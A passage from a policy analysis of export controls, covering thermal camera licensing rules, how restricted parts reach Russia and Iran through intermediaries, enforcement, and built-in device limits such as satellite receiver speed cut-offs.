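While the departments argued, an industry committee that advises the Commerce Department petitioned the department, citing foreign availability, the basis on which the government had approved the sale of Bryant's grinding machines in 1972. By 2008 the regulations set four tests for foreign availability. The product had to be on sale in the restricted country, come from outside the United States, match the American product in quality, and be plentiful enough to make the American control ineffective. For sales to China, the fourth test was whether Chinese producers could supply the Chinese military.

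The Sensors and Instrumentation Technical Advisory Committee's *Availability of Uncooled Thermal Imaging Cameras in Controlled Countries* (2008) profiles five Chinese makers. The committee looked only at China. Russia was the other large market under these controls, but its membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement made its status under the tests unclear.

| Company | Largest detector listed (pixels) | Source of detectors | Sales outside China |
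|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Dali | 384 × 288 | ULIS, France | distributors in Britain and Singapore |
| Guangzhou SAT | 640 × 480 | imported, apparently from ULIS | Europe, Asia, the Americas |
| Wuhan Guide | 384 × 288 | apparently ULIS | claimed more than 50 countries |
| Wuhan Huazhong Numerical Control | 320 × 240 | United States, by its own account, for some models | little sign of any |
| Nanjing Kuyee | 384 × 288 | apparently ULIS | little sign of any |

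The cameras were good. A detector that responds slowly to heat smears moving objects, and the US Army was then asking for a response time under 10 milliseconds in its next generation of detectors. ULIS often specified less than 7 milliseconds for its own. One SAT model had a resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, and the US government had until then treated equipment with that resolution as a munition. Wuhan Guide advertised its cameras as "license free", and one of Dali's British distributors told customers that the cameras weren't subject to American licensing because their detectors were European.

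Dali had also been developing its own detector since 2001, to avoid buying from others. By 2008 it had a prototype of 160 by 120 pixels. It planned to spend 50.65 million yuan (about $7 million at the time) from its stock-market listing on the project, and to raise capacity from 140 detectors a year to 3,500 by 2012. That target was less than 5 per cent of the roughly 74,000 uncooled cameras that American companies exported in 2010. So in 2008 China had an infrared camera industry but hardly any detector industry.

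The committee had an interest in the outcome, since its members included companies that exported thermal cameras. It had solid evidence that Chinese cameras were on the market, including product sheets, trade-fair photographs and foreign distributors. Its evidence on quantity was weaker, because it had no information on what the Chinese military bought or needed. It reasoned that companies could not sell so freely abroad unless they had already met that need, but a company may export because foreigners pay more. The claim that one company used American detectors is also a problem for the committee's case, because a camera built around an American part is poor evidence of a source outside the United States.

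A certified petition of this kind obliged the Commerce Department to act. In September 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a formal study in its *Foreign Availability Assessment* (2008). It expected the study to take 90 days and asked the public for evidence. The bureau's *Record of Comments* (2008) contains one reply, which arrived five days late from 3M, a manufacturer that sold thermal cameras for firefighters. 3M named three competing Chinese models but had no figures for Chinese output or sales. It said that licensing took up about three-quarters of one employee's time in the United States, plus work in its foreign subsidiaries, and that the paperwork and uncertain delivery times put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

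### The 2009 rule and the number 111,000

The relaxation that took effect on 22 May 2009 gave the committee little of what it had asked for. The rule (Federal Register, 2009) let exporters ship certain uncooled cameras without a licence to 36 destinations, including Japan, South Korea, Turkey, South Africa and all 27 countries then in the European Union. The cameras could have at most 111,000 pixels and run at no more than 60 frames a second, and buyers could not build them into other products.

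The committee had documented availability in China, but China was not among the 36 countries, so exporters still needed licences to send these cameras there. The rule also began requiring licences for slower cameras intended for certain Chinese military uses. According to the Bureau's paperwork statement, the rule rested largely on a proposal by the American Council for Thermal Imaging, the manufacturers' interest group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said the rule would help American companies compete "in their major markets", which were mostly allied countries. The rule's preamble cites other governments' licensing practices and the growing number of foreign suppliers, but doesn't mention the 2008 study.

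The Bureau kept some control over these sales in three ways:

- Exporters had to report each licence-free shipment twice a year, with the buyer's name and address, the model and the serial number. The Bureau expected about 30 companies to spend 60 hours a year on these reports and to save some 1,750 hours on licence applications.
- Sales to armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies still needed a licence everywhere but Canada.
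- Foreign military equipment containing one of these cameras needed American permission for re-export, however small the camera's share of its value.

The third condition resembled the see-through rule that had covered Boeing's airliners, but it applied only to military goods, so a foreign company could put an American camera into a civilian product without bringing the whole product under the rule.

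The preamble explains that pixels and frame rate matter because more pixels record more detail and more frames show motion more smoothly, but it does not explain why the limit was 111,000 pixels. The limit probably came from a commercial format of 384 by 288 pixels. A detector of that size has 110,592 pixels, the exact number in the Bureau's notice of September 2008. Two other round numbers from the debate are also just above the pixel counts of standard formats.

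| Detector format | Pixels | Nearby limit |
|---|---|---|
| 384 × 288 | 110,592 | 111,000, in the 2009 rule |
| 640 × 480 | 307,200 | 310,000, a size class in the Bureau's 2012 survey |
| 640 × 512 | 327,680 | 328,000, which a company proposed in 2016 |

A limit chosen this way follows what companies already sell, whereas the gyroscope limits at least correspond to an error over a flight. It is also a poor measure of military usefulness. With the same field of view, a 640-pixel-wide detector shows an object in the same detail as a 384-pixel one from about two-thirds further away. With a longer lens, the smaller detector can match that range, but its view is narrower. Wuhan Guide's IR513, a handheld device in the committee's report, had a 384 by 288 detector and a lens that covered 5.5 degrees. Each pixel therefore covered about 25 centimetres at one kilometre, so a standing person would appear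 seven pixels high and two wide. The device also contained a satellite receiver, a compass and a laser rangefinder, which together can give a target's coordinates.

### What the Bureau found in 2012

The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 45 American makers and sellers of night vision equipment for its 2012 assessment and found that 44 per cent bought at least some of their sensors from foreign suppliers. Of the uncooled camera makers that bought detectors from other companies, 52 per cent got some from abroad, mainly from SCD of Israel and from ULIS, a French company that also supplied their Chinese rivals.

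The Bureau also asked the companies to name their foreign competitors. It found suppliers in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement for every size of uncooled detector and camera, as these counts show.

| Pixels | Detector makers, member countries | Detector makers, other countries | Camera makers, member countries | Camera makers, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 111,000 | 17 | 2 | 40 | 13 |
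| 111,000 to 310,000 | 11 | 4 | 25 | 14 |
| Over 310,000 | 15 | 3 | 20 | 9 |

"Other countries" covers a broad group here. Across all types of night vision equipment, the companies named 24 competitors outside the membership: 11 in Israel, eight in China, two in Singapore and one each in Taiwan, Belarus and India. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan had said they followed the Wassenaar controls anyway. Only ten of the 24 were therefore in places that had made no such promise, and eight of those were in China, so the finding holds but depends heavily on China.

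The Bureau concluded that the number of pixels in an uncooled detector does not indicate military use. In 2010 American companies offered 57 uncooled camera models that they sold only for military use, and 27 of those had no more than 111,000 pixels. This undercut the distinction in the Bureau's rule from three years earlier, though the rule stayed in effect.

Exports of dual-use uncooled cameras rose by 68 per cent in 2010, the first full year of the new rule. That fits the manufacturers' complaint about licences, but sales inside the United States, which had never needed a licence, also jumped that year, and recovery from the recession probably explains part of both increases. The American share of world exports in the relevant customs categories fell from 18.6 per cent in 2002 to 8.2 per cent in 2010, while China and South Korea gained the most. Those categories include other goods, so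 the figures show a trend in the wider industry rather than the effect of camera licences.

### Tighter for armies, then looser

The next change, in October 2016, tightened controls on military buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement for military users from a few types of infrared camera to nearly all listed infrared detectors and cameras. It also added cameras limited to nine frames a second, which had mostly not needed licences. In a companion rule, the State Department (2016) revised the part of the Munitions List that covers imaging equipment.

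Companies objected that no other government treated the nine-frame cameras as dual-use items, and that shops sold them to ordinary consumers. The Bureau replied that it knew of such cameras in foreign military equipment, and that sellers needed a licence only when they knew or had reason to know of a military buyer or use. It refused to free cameras of up to 328,000 pixels, or to apply the milder licensing policy to every camera at or below 60 frames a second. But it dropped its plan to abolish the licence-free arrangement of 2009 after companies pointed out that the proposed replacement was narrower and would, for example, have required licences again for cameras going to Mexico. It also exempted equipment that allied forces take with them on deployment.

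The military licence requirement lasted just over seven more years for allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024), in force from 8 March, removed it for most infrared cameras going to armed forces in Country Group A:1, mostly American allies in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau had approved thousands of applications for these exports since 2009 and refused none. It also said that thermal cameras had become ordinary commercial goods, commonly used since the pandemic for fever checks at building entrances, and that companies outside the United States, including in China, now made them in large numbers.

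The stronger reason is that officials were not refusing any licences. They could still learn who was buying from licences they always granted, and the Bureau had wanted that information in 2009. After 15 years it judged the information no longer worth the work. Foreign availability explains why American companies were losing orders, but it would not have justified lifting the controls if officials had been finding dangerous buyers among the allied armies.

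Many of the controls stayed in place. Exports to military buyers outside the allied group still needed a licence, as did exports of cameras for use in foreign military equipment anywhere but Canada. The 2024 text still included the limits of 111,000 pixels and 60 frames a second. By August 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Thermal imaging camera reporting*, exporters had to report only licence-free exports of more than 100 cameras built as monoculars or binoculars, the forms most useful to soldiers. Australia, Canada and Britain were exempt.

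Meanwhile, Chinese makers had moved beyond assembling cameras around imported parts. Wuhan Guide, Dali and Raytron now make their own detectors. Raytron, which sells cameras under the name InfiRay, does not appear in the 2008 report. Chinese thermal cameras are used on small drones in the war in Ukraine, and since 2023 China has required export licences for some infrared cameras made for drones. The 2024 rule shows that the Chinese makers matter, but it contains no sales figures from which to work out their market share.

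Chinese cameras were comparable on paper, but there was evidently still some demand in China for Western ones. LexBlog reports that the American company Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million to settle 19 alleged violations between 2017 and 2024, including nine shipments of listed cameras from a Swedish affiliate to China without American permission.

### Cooled cameras and bare detectors

Controls on cooled infrared equipment did not give way as those on uncooled cameras did, although foreign companies made that equipment too. In the 2012 survey, American companies named 60 foreign makers of uncooled cameras in 18 countries, but only ten makers of cooled detectors in six countries. The leading makers of cooled detectors were Sofradir of France, Selex of Britain, AIM of Germany and SCD of Israel. Five of the six countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the sixth, Israel, followed the Wassenaar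 controls. The companies could name only rivals they had met in the market, so a Chinese laboratory that supplied only the Chinese army would not have appeared.

Cooled cameras also had fewer civilian customers than uncooled ones. In 2010 American companies sold 68 lines of cooled camera for military use only, against 30 for dual use, and exported almost no dual-use cooled detectors. Few firefighters or building inspectors need a camera with a built-in cooler. Strict controls therefore cost companies less in lost trade, and there was less pressure to relax them. Most cooled equipment has stayed under the stricter Munitions List, and the Department of Energy still describes cooled cameras as typical of the items on it.

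Uncooled detector arrays serve the same civilian market as the cameras, yet exporting them still requires a licence, even to close allies. The 2024 rule left that requirement in place. The 2009 preamble gives part of the reason where it discusses cameras that buyers would build into other products. Officials could not judge the risk without knowing what the product was, and the final use of an array is even harder to tell than that of a camera.

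A buyer could in principle get detector arrays by taking them out of finished cameras. The committee put the imported detector at no more than 10 per cent of the price of a Kuyee camera, which cost $15,000 to $20,000. Anyone who bought the cameras for their detectors would have paid at least ten times what the detectors were worth. Licensing the array more strictly than the camera therefore made some sense, though the argument weakens as cameras get cheaper.

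The licence requirement for arrays also hurt American exports. From 2007 to 2010 American companies exported only hundreds of dual-use uncooled arrays, but tens of thousands of cameras each year. Some told the Bureau that the munitions rules, which covered most arrays, drove foreign customers away. A camera maker abroad would naturally buy from ULIS instead.

### Who made the rivals?

Manufacturers said the controls had created their competitors. There is good evidence that licences sent European customers elsewhere, since rival sellers advertised their freedom from American rules. But the licences were mostly for sales to Europe and Japan, so European and Japanese companies would have gained first. Dali wanted to stop buying French detectors as much as American ones, and it would have had the same reason to build its own if American detectors had been freely on sale.

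French sales explain more about the Chinese camera makers of 2008. According to the Bureau's 2012 assessment, French licensing policy was much less restrictive than American policy, and France authorised sales to China. At least three, and probably four, of the five companies in the committee's report relied on ULIS. Without ULIS, they would have had to buy from the few other makers, mostly American, Japanese and Israeli, or use Dali's prototype, which had about a sixth as many pixels as the French detector in Dali's better cameras. French detectors let Chinese companies learn to design, brand and distribute cameras years before anyone in China could supply the detector. They may also have slowed Chinese work on detectors, because a company that can import a good part has less reason to develop its own.

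The third possibility is that Chinese demand would have produced the industry anyway. Power companies, mines, hospitals and the army all wanted the cameras, and the state was already backing the makers. Dali grew out of a provincial testing institute, Wuhan Guide's cameras were part of a national technology programme, and Huazhong Numerical Control had won $24 million in government contracts, mostly before it turned to infrared. Demand on that scale would probably have led to a Chinese detector eventually, but it does not explain why Chinese cameras were on sale in Birmingham and Las Vegas by 2008.

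The most plausible explanation combines the last two. Demand and state support made a Chinese industry likely, and French detectors brought it forward by several years. American controls mostly determined whose detectors were in the early cameras. If France, Japan and Israel had matched the American policy towards China, they would probably have delayed the Chinese companies without stopping them for good, much as the refusal of 1961 delayed Soviet bearing production.

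Better evidence could overturn that judgement. Comparing yearly French detector exports to China with Chinese detector output would show whether local production grew when French supply was plentiful or when it was short. The committee gave the Commerce Department an estimate of those exports in 2008 but left it out of its report. A comparison with a similar part that no government restricted, such as the image chips in phone cameras, would also help. If Chinese makers caught up in those chips at about the same pace, neither the controls nor French sales made much difference.

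The 2009 rule makes it possible to test the manufacturers' claim that licences were driving customers away. The rule removed the licence requirement for cameras of up to 111,000 pixels going to 36 destinations, and kept it for larger cameras and other destinations. If the claim were right, American sales should have recovered faster where the requirement was removed. The 2012 assessment gives only the combined rise of 68 per cent. The Commerce Department has the data to separate the two groups, since exporters reported every licence-free shipment and applied for a licence for the rest, but it said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the reports.

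## How do restricted parts reach forbidden buyers through ordinary trade?

Most restricted parts that reach forbidden buyers travel as ordinary merchandise, in sales that look normal to almost everyone who handles them. The French detectors in the Chinese cameras of 2008 were an exception, because France had allowed their export. Diversion occurs when an exported item passes to a user or a use that the exporting government did not approve. Some buyers instead acquire goods legally inside a country and then export them without a licence. Prosecutors and auditors have described both practices, and since 2022 Ukrainian investigators have documented the results by taking apart weapons Russia has fired.

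### The usual routes

Export law applies at the border, so a purchase inside the country usually needs no licence. An American company may sell a listed gyroscope to another American company without checking the buyer's identity, unless it knows or has reason to know that the buyer will export the part. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony for the congressional audit office GAO, described how little prevents such a sale from leading to an illegal export. Iraq's submarine-missile gyroscopes were also first sold domestically, between two businesses in one Russian town.

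Other buyers lie about the purpose. In a case that Kutz cites, two people arranged to send American triggered spark gaps to Pakistan after claiming that the parts were for medical use. A triggered spark gap is a high-voltage switch that is used in medical equipment but can also set off a nuclear weapon, so somebody who sees only the order form can't tell whether such a claim is true. One of the two people was sentenced to three years in prison in 2005.

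Restricted parts reach Russia mainly through trading firms in third countries. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, says that American and European parts usually pass through "a chain of three or four intermediaries", according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Most countries have not joined the sanctions, so a trader in one of them may break no local law by selling to Russia. American law covers re-exports, but prosecutors can seldom reach a trader whose own government disregards that law. UAS Vision's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Made Almost Entirely from Western Components*, which summarises a press investigation, cites customs data showing 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made parts into Russia between January 2024 and March 2025.

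Many sellers in such a chain don't know where the goods are going. Chip makers sell much of their output through distributors, which supply thousands of smaller firms and brokers. American rules forbid sellers from deliberately ignoring warning signs, but an order for a few thousand diodes from an established electronics dealer contains none.

Many useful parts also fall below every performance threshold, so they need a licence only if they are going to a place such as Russia or Iran. By the time the destination is clear, the parts may be several sales past the last person who had to know the rule. Yurchenko (2026), in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, gives an extreme example, the prepaid SIM card, which no government is going to put on a control list. Ukrainian investigators found eight of these cards, from a Lithuanian mobile operator,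 in drones that Russia launched in 2025. With such a card, a drone can report its position over the phone network and receive course changes.

### Twelve items and a company that did not exist

Between May 2008 and June 2009, GAO investigators tested the domestic route at the request of a US House subcommittee. They set up a fake company with a website and rented mailboxes, and asked officials which items terrorists and foreign governments wanted most. They then approached American manufacturers and distributors, but not private sellers or auction sites.

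The investigators reported on twelve items, seven dual-use and five military, and found suppliers willing to provide all of them. They bought ten for about $14,300 in total. A distributor lent them the eleventh, a pair of encrypted radios of a model US Special Operations forces used, and offered one investigator a job selling the radios on commission. The twelfth was an oscilloscope that cost more than $7,500, which they decided not to buy because of the cost, but they confirmed that they could have bought it without any verification.

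| Item | Sensitive use, according to GAO | Price | Further units the seller quoted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyro chip | steering guided missiles | $3,146 | 10 |
| Accelerometer | guided bombs, measuring nuclear explosions | $2,766 | none |
| Inclinometer (measures tilt) | improvised bombs | $548 | up to 40 |
| Two microwave amplifiers | military radar | $227 | up to 99 |
| Triggered spark gap | detonating nuclear weapons | $735 | up to 100 |
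| Night-vision monocular | finding targets at night | $3,600 | unlimited, as an approved reseller |

The gyro chip seems to have been the same kind of sensor that cost Boeing $15 million in penalties. Its manufacturer trained its staff on export law, hired consultants, warned the buyer that the State Department's rules applied to any export, and asked for a signed statement about the end user. The investigators put false information in the statement. The company didn't verify it and had no duty to do so.

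With the manufacturers' help, the investigators then obtained dummy versions of several items, including a gyro chip and an accelerometer. They posted them to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology, where the local police were expecting them. The parcels left the United States without inspection. Several agencies told GAO that there was no practical way to search every unsuspicious parcel and traveller leaving the country.

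GAO chose the items itself, so the exercise cannot show how often real smugglers succeed. Investigators sometimes catch real smugglers by setting up fake companies of their own. In 2007 US immigration and customs agents used an undercover company to catch a man trying to buy the same type of accelerometer for China, and he was sentenced to 12 months in prison. But the exercise does weaken the reasoning behind the Boeing penalty, because the State Department punished the export of sensors fixed inside airliners when anyone with a mailbox and a credit card could have bought the same kind of sensor separately.

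The results also suggest that making sellers check their domestic customers may not be enough. One seller searched public records for the fictitious buyer and found nothing suspicious. Another asked for military identification and accepted a forgery. Checks like these would stop careless buyers and burden every honest one, but an organised purchasing network would probably get through.

### The navigation unit at Tower 22

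On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in northern Jordan, killing three US soldiers and injuring more than 40 others. Investigators identified it as an Iranian Shahed, a drone that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. According to court documents, the navigation unit came from SDRA, a company in Tehran. Prosecutors allege that about 99 per cent of the company's sales of these units in 2021 and 2022 went to the Aerospace Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

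On 16 December 2024, police arrested SDRA's founder, Mohammad Abedini, in Italy, and Mahdi Sadeghi, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, in Massachusetts. The Justice Department (2024) charged both with export violations. It also charged Abedini with providing a terrorist organisation with material support that resulted in the three deaths.

The Justice Department's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran* describes how the parts reached Iran. Around 2016 Sadeghi went to Iran to raise money for a start-up that made wearable fitness sensors. An Iranian government foundation provided the money, and in return Sadeghi and others set up a company in Iran, which signed a contract with SDRA. Abedini established a Swiss front company, Illumove, which obtained a contract from Analog Devices, with Sadeghi's help, to develop a product for evaluating the American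 company's chips. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and IMUs then went to Iran through Illumove. Illumove would have looked like an ordinary customer, a small European engineering firm that needed samples, to anyone at Analog Devices who did not know about Abedini.

On 13 July 2026 a Boston jury convicted Sadeghi on three of five counts, one of conspiracy and two of breaking the sanctions, and acquitted him on the other two (Raymond, 2026). Each conviction carries up to 20 years in prison, and Judge Indira Talwani set sentencing for 13 October. Abedini has not stood trial. Italy released him after a month, apparently in exchange for an Italian journalist whom Iran had detained three days after Abedini's arrest. The United States lists him as a fugitive.

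Nobody has proved in court that the parts from Massachusetts were in the drone that hit Tower 22. The Justice Department says only that some were of the same types that SDRA used. According to ABC News' *US citizen is found guilty of helping export tech to Iran* (2026), the judge kept the drone out of the trial, and prosecutors conceded beforehand that they had no evidence Sadeghi knew of the alleged link between his exports and the drone. His lawyer argued that there was no proof the parts had reached Iran at all, and that Illumove was a real company, but the jury convicted him on at least two counts.

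Prosecutors did not have to show that the sensors met any performance threshold, because the charges rested on the American embargo against Iran, which covers almost any product. The sensors may not have been very accurate, since a satellite-guided drone can fly on industrial or even consumer parts. The embargo was therefore the only rule likely to cover such exports. The dealings began around 2016, but the arrests did not come until eight years later, and the conviction took another year and a half.

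### What investigators find in the wreckage

Ukraine has examined more captured electronics than any country before it. LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the country's military intelligence service had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems. The prosecutor general's office has a separate catalogue of more than 16,000 components from over 30 countries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in October 2025 that the 549 drones and missiles used in a single night's attack contained 102,785 foreign parts, according to AFP's *Western parts found in Russian drones, missiles* (2025). That is about 187 per weapon. The total must be an estimate based on earlier examinations, since nobody could have recovered all 549.

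The next table compares four counts by country. The first comes from a study by a Ukrainian-American expert group and the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) summarised. The second comes from a public database from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, on which the Kyiv Independent reported. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) provides the last two, which cover one Geran-4 and one Geran-5. Both are jet-powered models in Russia's Geran family of drones, which began as copies of the Shahed.

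| Weapons examined | Date | Foreign parts | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drone models | August 2023 | 174 | 69% | not published |
| Many types of weapon | December 2023 | 2,453 | 74% | 4% |
| One Geran-4 | August 2026 | 98 | 78% | 10% |
| One Geran-5 | September 2026 | 115 | 70% | 10% |

Switzerland came second in the 2023 database with 120 parts, ahead of Japan with 96. These figures go by the brand on the part, which may have been made or sold in another country. They also count a diode that costs a few cents the same as a processor. Forgers sometimes relabel cheap chips as better ones, so careful investigators describe markings as "consistent with" a given manufacturer.

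Most of the parts are ordinary. Investigators list microchips, transistors, diodes, antennas, satellite receivers and fuel pumps. In the newest Gerans, American chips run the flight computers, distribute power and control the engine. The parts also include motion sensors. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence officers showed foreign diplomats an inertial module with parts from Texas Instruments and the Japanese company TDK, according to ArmyInform (2026). Both companies supply makers of commercial electronics. The CSIS (2026) study of the Geran programme also describes off-the-shelf commercial electronics from Chinese markets.

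The parts' manufacturing dates matter more than their makers' nationalities. Yurchenko obtained a Ukrainian military intelligence report on a Geran-4 that came down in the Kyiv region on 12 August 2026. Of the twelve parts with readable date codes, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. Several timing chips had markings consistent with CTS Corporation, an American company, and the newest of these dated from March 2026. A power diode attributed to Vishay, also American, dated from the seventh week of 2026, and a microcontroller attributed to STMicroelectronics, headquartered in Switzerland, dated from the sixth.

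The newest chip therefore took at most about five months to get from the factory into a drone over Ukraine, including the time to sell it, ship it, solder it to a circuit board and install the board. Legitimate electronics often take as long to get from chip factory to finished product. The older parts may have taken a year or two, and 86 of the 98 parts had no readable date, so five months is Russia's best case, not an average. Still, it shows that Russia is not relying only on stocks from before the war.

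Vishay and STMicroelectronics told the journalists that they comply with export law, but neither explained how the parts got there. CTS did not respond. The companies may not know. The markings on the STMicroelectronics chip indicate that a plant in Malaysia assembled and tested it, so it may never have passed through European customs. A manufacturer in China builds the flight computers of both new Gerans to order for the Russian drone factory at Alabuga. One Chinese company can thus sell an American chip to another, and the chip can arrive in Russia inside a Chinese flight computer.

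This helps to reconcile two figures. American brands make up more than 70 per cent of the foreign parts in the newest drones, yet Russia gets nearly 90 per cent of its restricted technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Bloomberg's figure rests on people familiar with unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check it. It covers all restricted technology and appears to be based on where shipments came from, whereas the wreckage counts are based on the brand name on each part. Both figures can be true if China is selling Russia its own goods and passing on other countries' goods.

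### A list made from the wreckage

A performance threshold does not catch parts like these. In 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain responded with a shared list of the goods that Russia's weapons makers most needed, the Common High Priority List. They drew heavily on what investigators had found in Russian weapons. The list began with nine entries and had grown to 50 by February 2024.

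Each entry is a six-digit customs code that traders everywhere put on their shipping papers. One code covers processors and controllers, from the cheapest to the most advanced, and another covers ball bearings. The governments sorted the codes into four tiers. Integrated circuits are in the first because Russia needs them for its guided weapons and cannot make enough of its own. The second tier includes radio navigation equipment and certain capacitors, the third includes bearings and aircraft navigation instruments, and the fourth includes machines for making and testing electronics.

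A customs clerk or a bank employee can apply this list from an invoice, whereas an official who uses a threshold needs the data sheet. The list shows companies where to check more carefully, for instance when a trading firm founded after the invasion suddenly orders large quantities of chips, but it doesn't ban trade in these goods with the rest of the world. Since March 2024 the EU has also required its exporters to put a clause in many contracts for such goods that forbids resale to Russia.

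Direct shipments from Europe and America to Russia mostly stopped, and dealers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates quickly took over. The KSE Institute valued Russia's imports of these priority goods at about $8.8 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the invasion. In late December 2023 the US government threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese customs data analysed by Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment show that China's exports of priority goods to Russia peaked at over $600 million that month and fell to little more than $300 million a month by the following spring. Part of that fall may reflect an unusually high December, but banks in several countries also began to refuse or delay Russian payments.

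Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russian buyers for goods under Western controls rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers in other countries. The value of Russia's imports can therefore stay almost unchanged while the quantity falls sharply. If the same increase had applied to all the priority goods Russia imported in 2023, a bill 10 per cent lower would have bought only about half as many goods. That is a rough upper limit on the fall in quantity, because prices had probably not risen so far by 2023, and Russian buyers may also have switched to more expensive models under the same customs code.

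### Failure, or friction?

People who think the controls have failed can point to the August Geran-4. Four years after the restrictions began, new American chips were reaching a drone factory within months, and Russia had gone from importing Iranian drones in 2022 to mass-producing jet-powered ones. There is also little hope of cutting off Russia's supply of parts. If it builds 5,000 drones a month with 100 foreign parts in each, it needs six million parts a year. The chip industry sells around a trillion a year, so Russia would need about six out of every million.

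The higher prices may not do much to deter a government at war either. If the foreign electronics in a drone cost $2,000 at normal prices, an 87 per cent increase would add $1,740. Most estimates for a Geran-2, the older propeller model, range from $20,000 to $50,000, so the drone would become between 3 and 9 per cent more expensive.

Those who think the controls work point to what Russia has had to change. Vlasiuk said in September 2025 that the newest Iskander ballistic missiles contained fewer American and European components than those of 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. He called the local chips poor in quality "so far", though he had seen no effect on the missiles' performance. UNITED24 Media also compared a drone from 2026 with one from February 2025 and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler Western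 ones. By May 2026, according to Shumlianskyi, Chinese components made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics that investigators identified in the Geran-2. He notes that Russia can buy them without the middlemen and extra costs that Western parts now involve.

But the same substitution weakens later controls. Each time Russia replaces an American chip with a Chinese one, Western governments lose the ability to withhold that part, much as foreign manufacturers escape American re-export rules by designing out American parts. In the newest models, only about a tenth of the foreign parts are Chinese so far. Designers may prefer well-documented American chips when working quickly, then replace them once production has settled. Jet-powered drones may also need parts that have no good Chinese equivalent yet. If the first explanation is right, the Chinese share in the Geran-4 should rise over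 the next two years, as it did in the Geran-2. If it stays at a tenth, Western chips are harder to replace than they seemed to be in the Geran-2, and stricter enforcement would be more useful.

There is good evidence that prices rose and reasonable evidence that quantities fell, at least for the first two years. The evidence for delay is weak, given the date codes. None of this shows that Russia has built fewer drones than it otherwise would have, because engines, explosives, labour or money may have limited production more than chips did. Supply friction could matter more for ballistic missiles, which Russia makes in smaller numbers and from more specialised parts, but changing suppliers seems to have done no visible harm there either.

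### Who is punished

The friction depends on intermediaries thinking they might get caught. Since January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million, and two of the six also involved China, according to a tabulation by the law firm Gibson Dunn cited by YAC News. In the same period the Bureau fined Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment, $252 million and the design-software company Cadence $95 million over exports to China, together more than sixty times the Russian total.

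The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because a fine partly reflects the size of the business involved, and Applied Materials sells very expensive machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. Still, other decisions fit the same pattern as the fines. The Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, its task force on Russian sanctions and export cases, on 5 February 2025. The Bureau also went more than a year without adding anyone to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods. On 25 November 2026 it resumed by listing seven companies, which it accused of diverting advanced computing chips.

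The fines in the six Russian cases averaged about $930,000. A firm that stood to earn $200,000 from an illegal sale could expect to profit unless the chance of such a fine was above one in five. Fines hardly threaten a foreign trading company with few assets and no American office, so the main instrument against it is the Entity List. Traders can easily escape the list by registering a new company before officials blacklist the old one. For this reason, the Bureau began listing Hong Kong addresses as well as company names in June 2024.

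Prison is a stronger deterrent, but the United States can imprison only people it can arrest. In September 2026, a court sentenced an Iranian citizen to 18 months for a scheme to send sonar parts from a company in Washington state to Iran, according to KIRO 7's *Iranian nat'l sentenced to 18 mo. for scheme to send military sonar* (2026). The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizen Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison* describes the case of Kambiz Attar Kashani, a dual American and Iranian citizen who conspired to export electronics and other technology to users that included Iran's government. However, Abedini, whom prosecutors place at the centre of the Tower 22 case, returned home.

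Vlasiuk wants governments to prosecute the intermediaries and make manufacturers answer for their end users. Manufacturers could do more by demanding sales records from their distributors and comparing the codes on recovered parts with their own shipping data, which would at least identify the first buyer. Going beyond the first buyer to trace a diode that costs a few cents and sells by the billion would cost more than the diode is worth. Banks are a better target for pressure, because every intermediary in the chain has to be paid and a bank has much more to lose than a trading company. The fall in Chinese shipments after December 2023 is the best evidence that pressure on banks works, but Russia and China can move the payments to small regional banks that do no business in dollars. Beijing could do more than any Western bank regulator, and in November 2026 it began to require licences for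 some of the drone engines and radio modules that Russia uses.

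## Can a limit be built into the device itself?

A built-in limit is a restriction on performance or use that the maker puts into a device before selling it. Governments like these limits because they remain in the device even if dishonest dealers resell it to a drone factory. Satellite receivers and thermal cameras have had such limits for many years, and American lawmakers now want something similar for AI chips.

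### Receivers that go blank at speed

Many commercial satellite navigation receivers stop giving a position once they calculate that they are moving too fast or flying too high. The traditional limits are 1,000 knots (514 metres per second) and 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres). Engineers still call them the CoCom limits, after the Western export committee that closed in 1994. The MTCR used the same figures in the 1990s, and the American Munitions List used them for many years.

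Those texts joined the figures with "and", so they covered only receivers that could work beyond both at once. Some makers cut off their receivers at either figure, presumably to be safe. Those receivers stopped working in weather balloons, which climb past 18 kilometres but only at roughly the speed of a bicycle.

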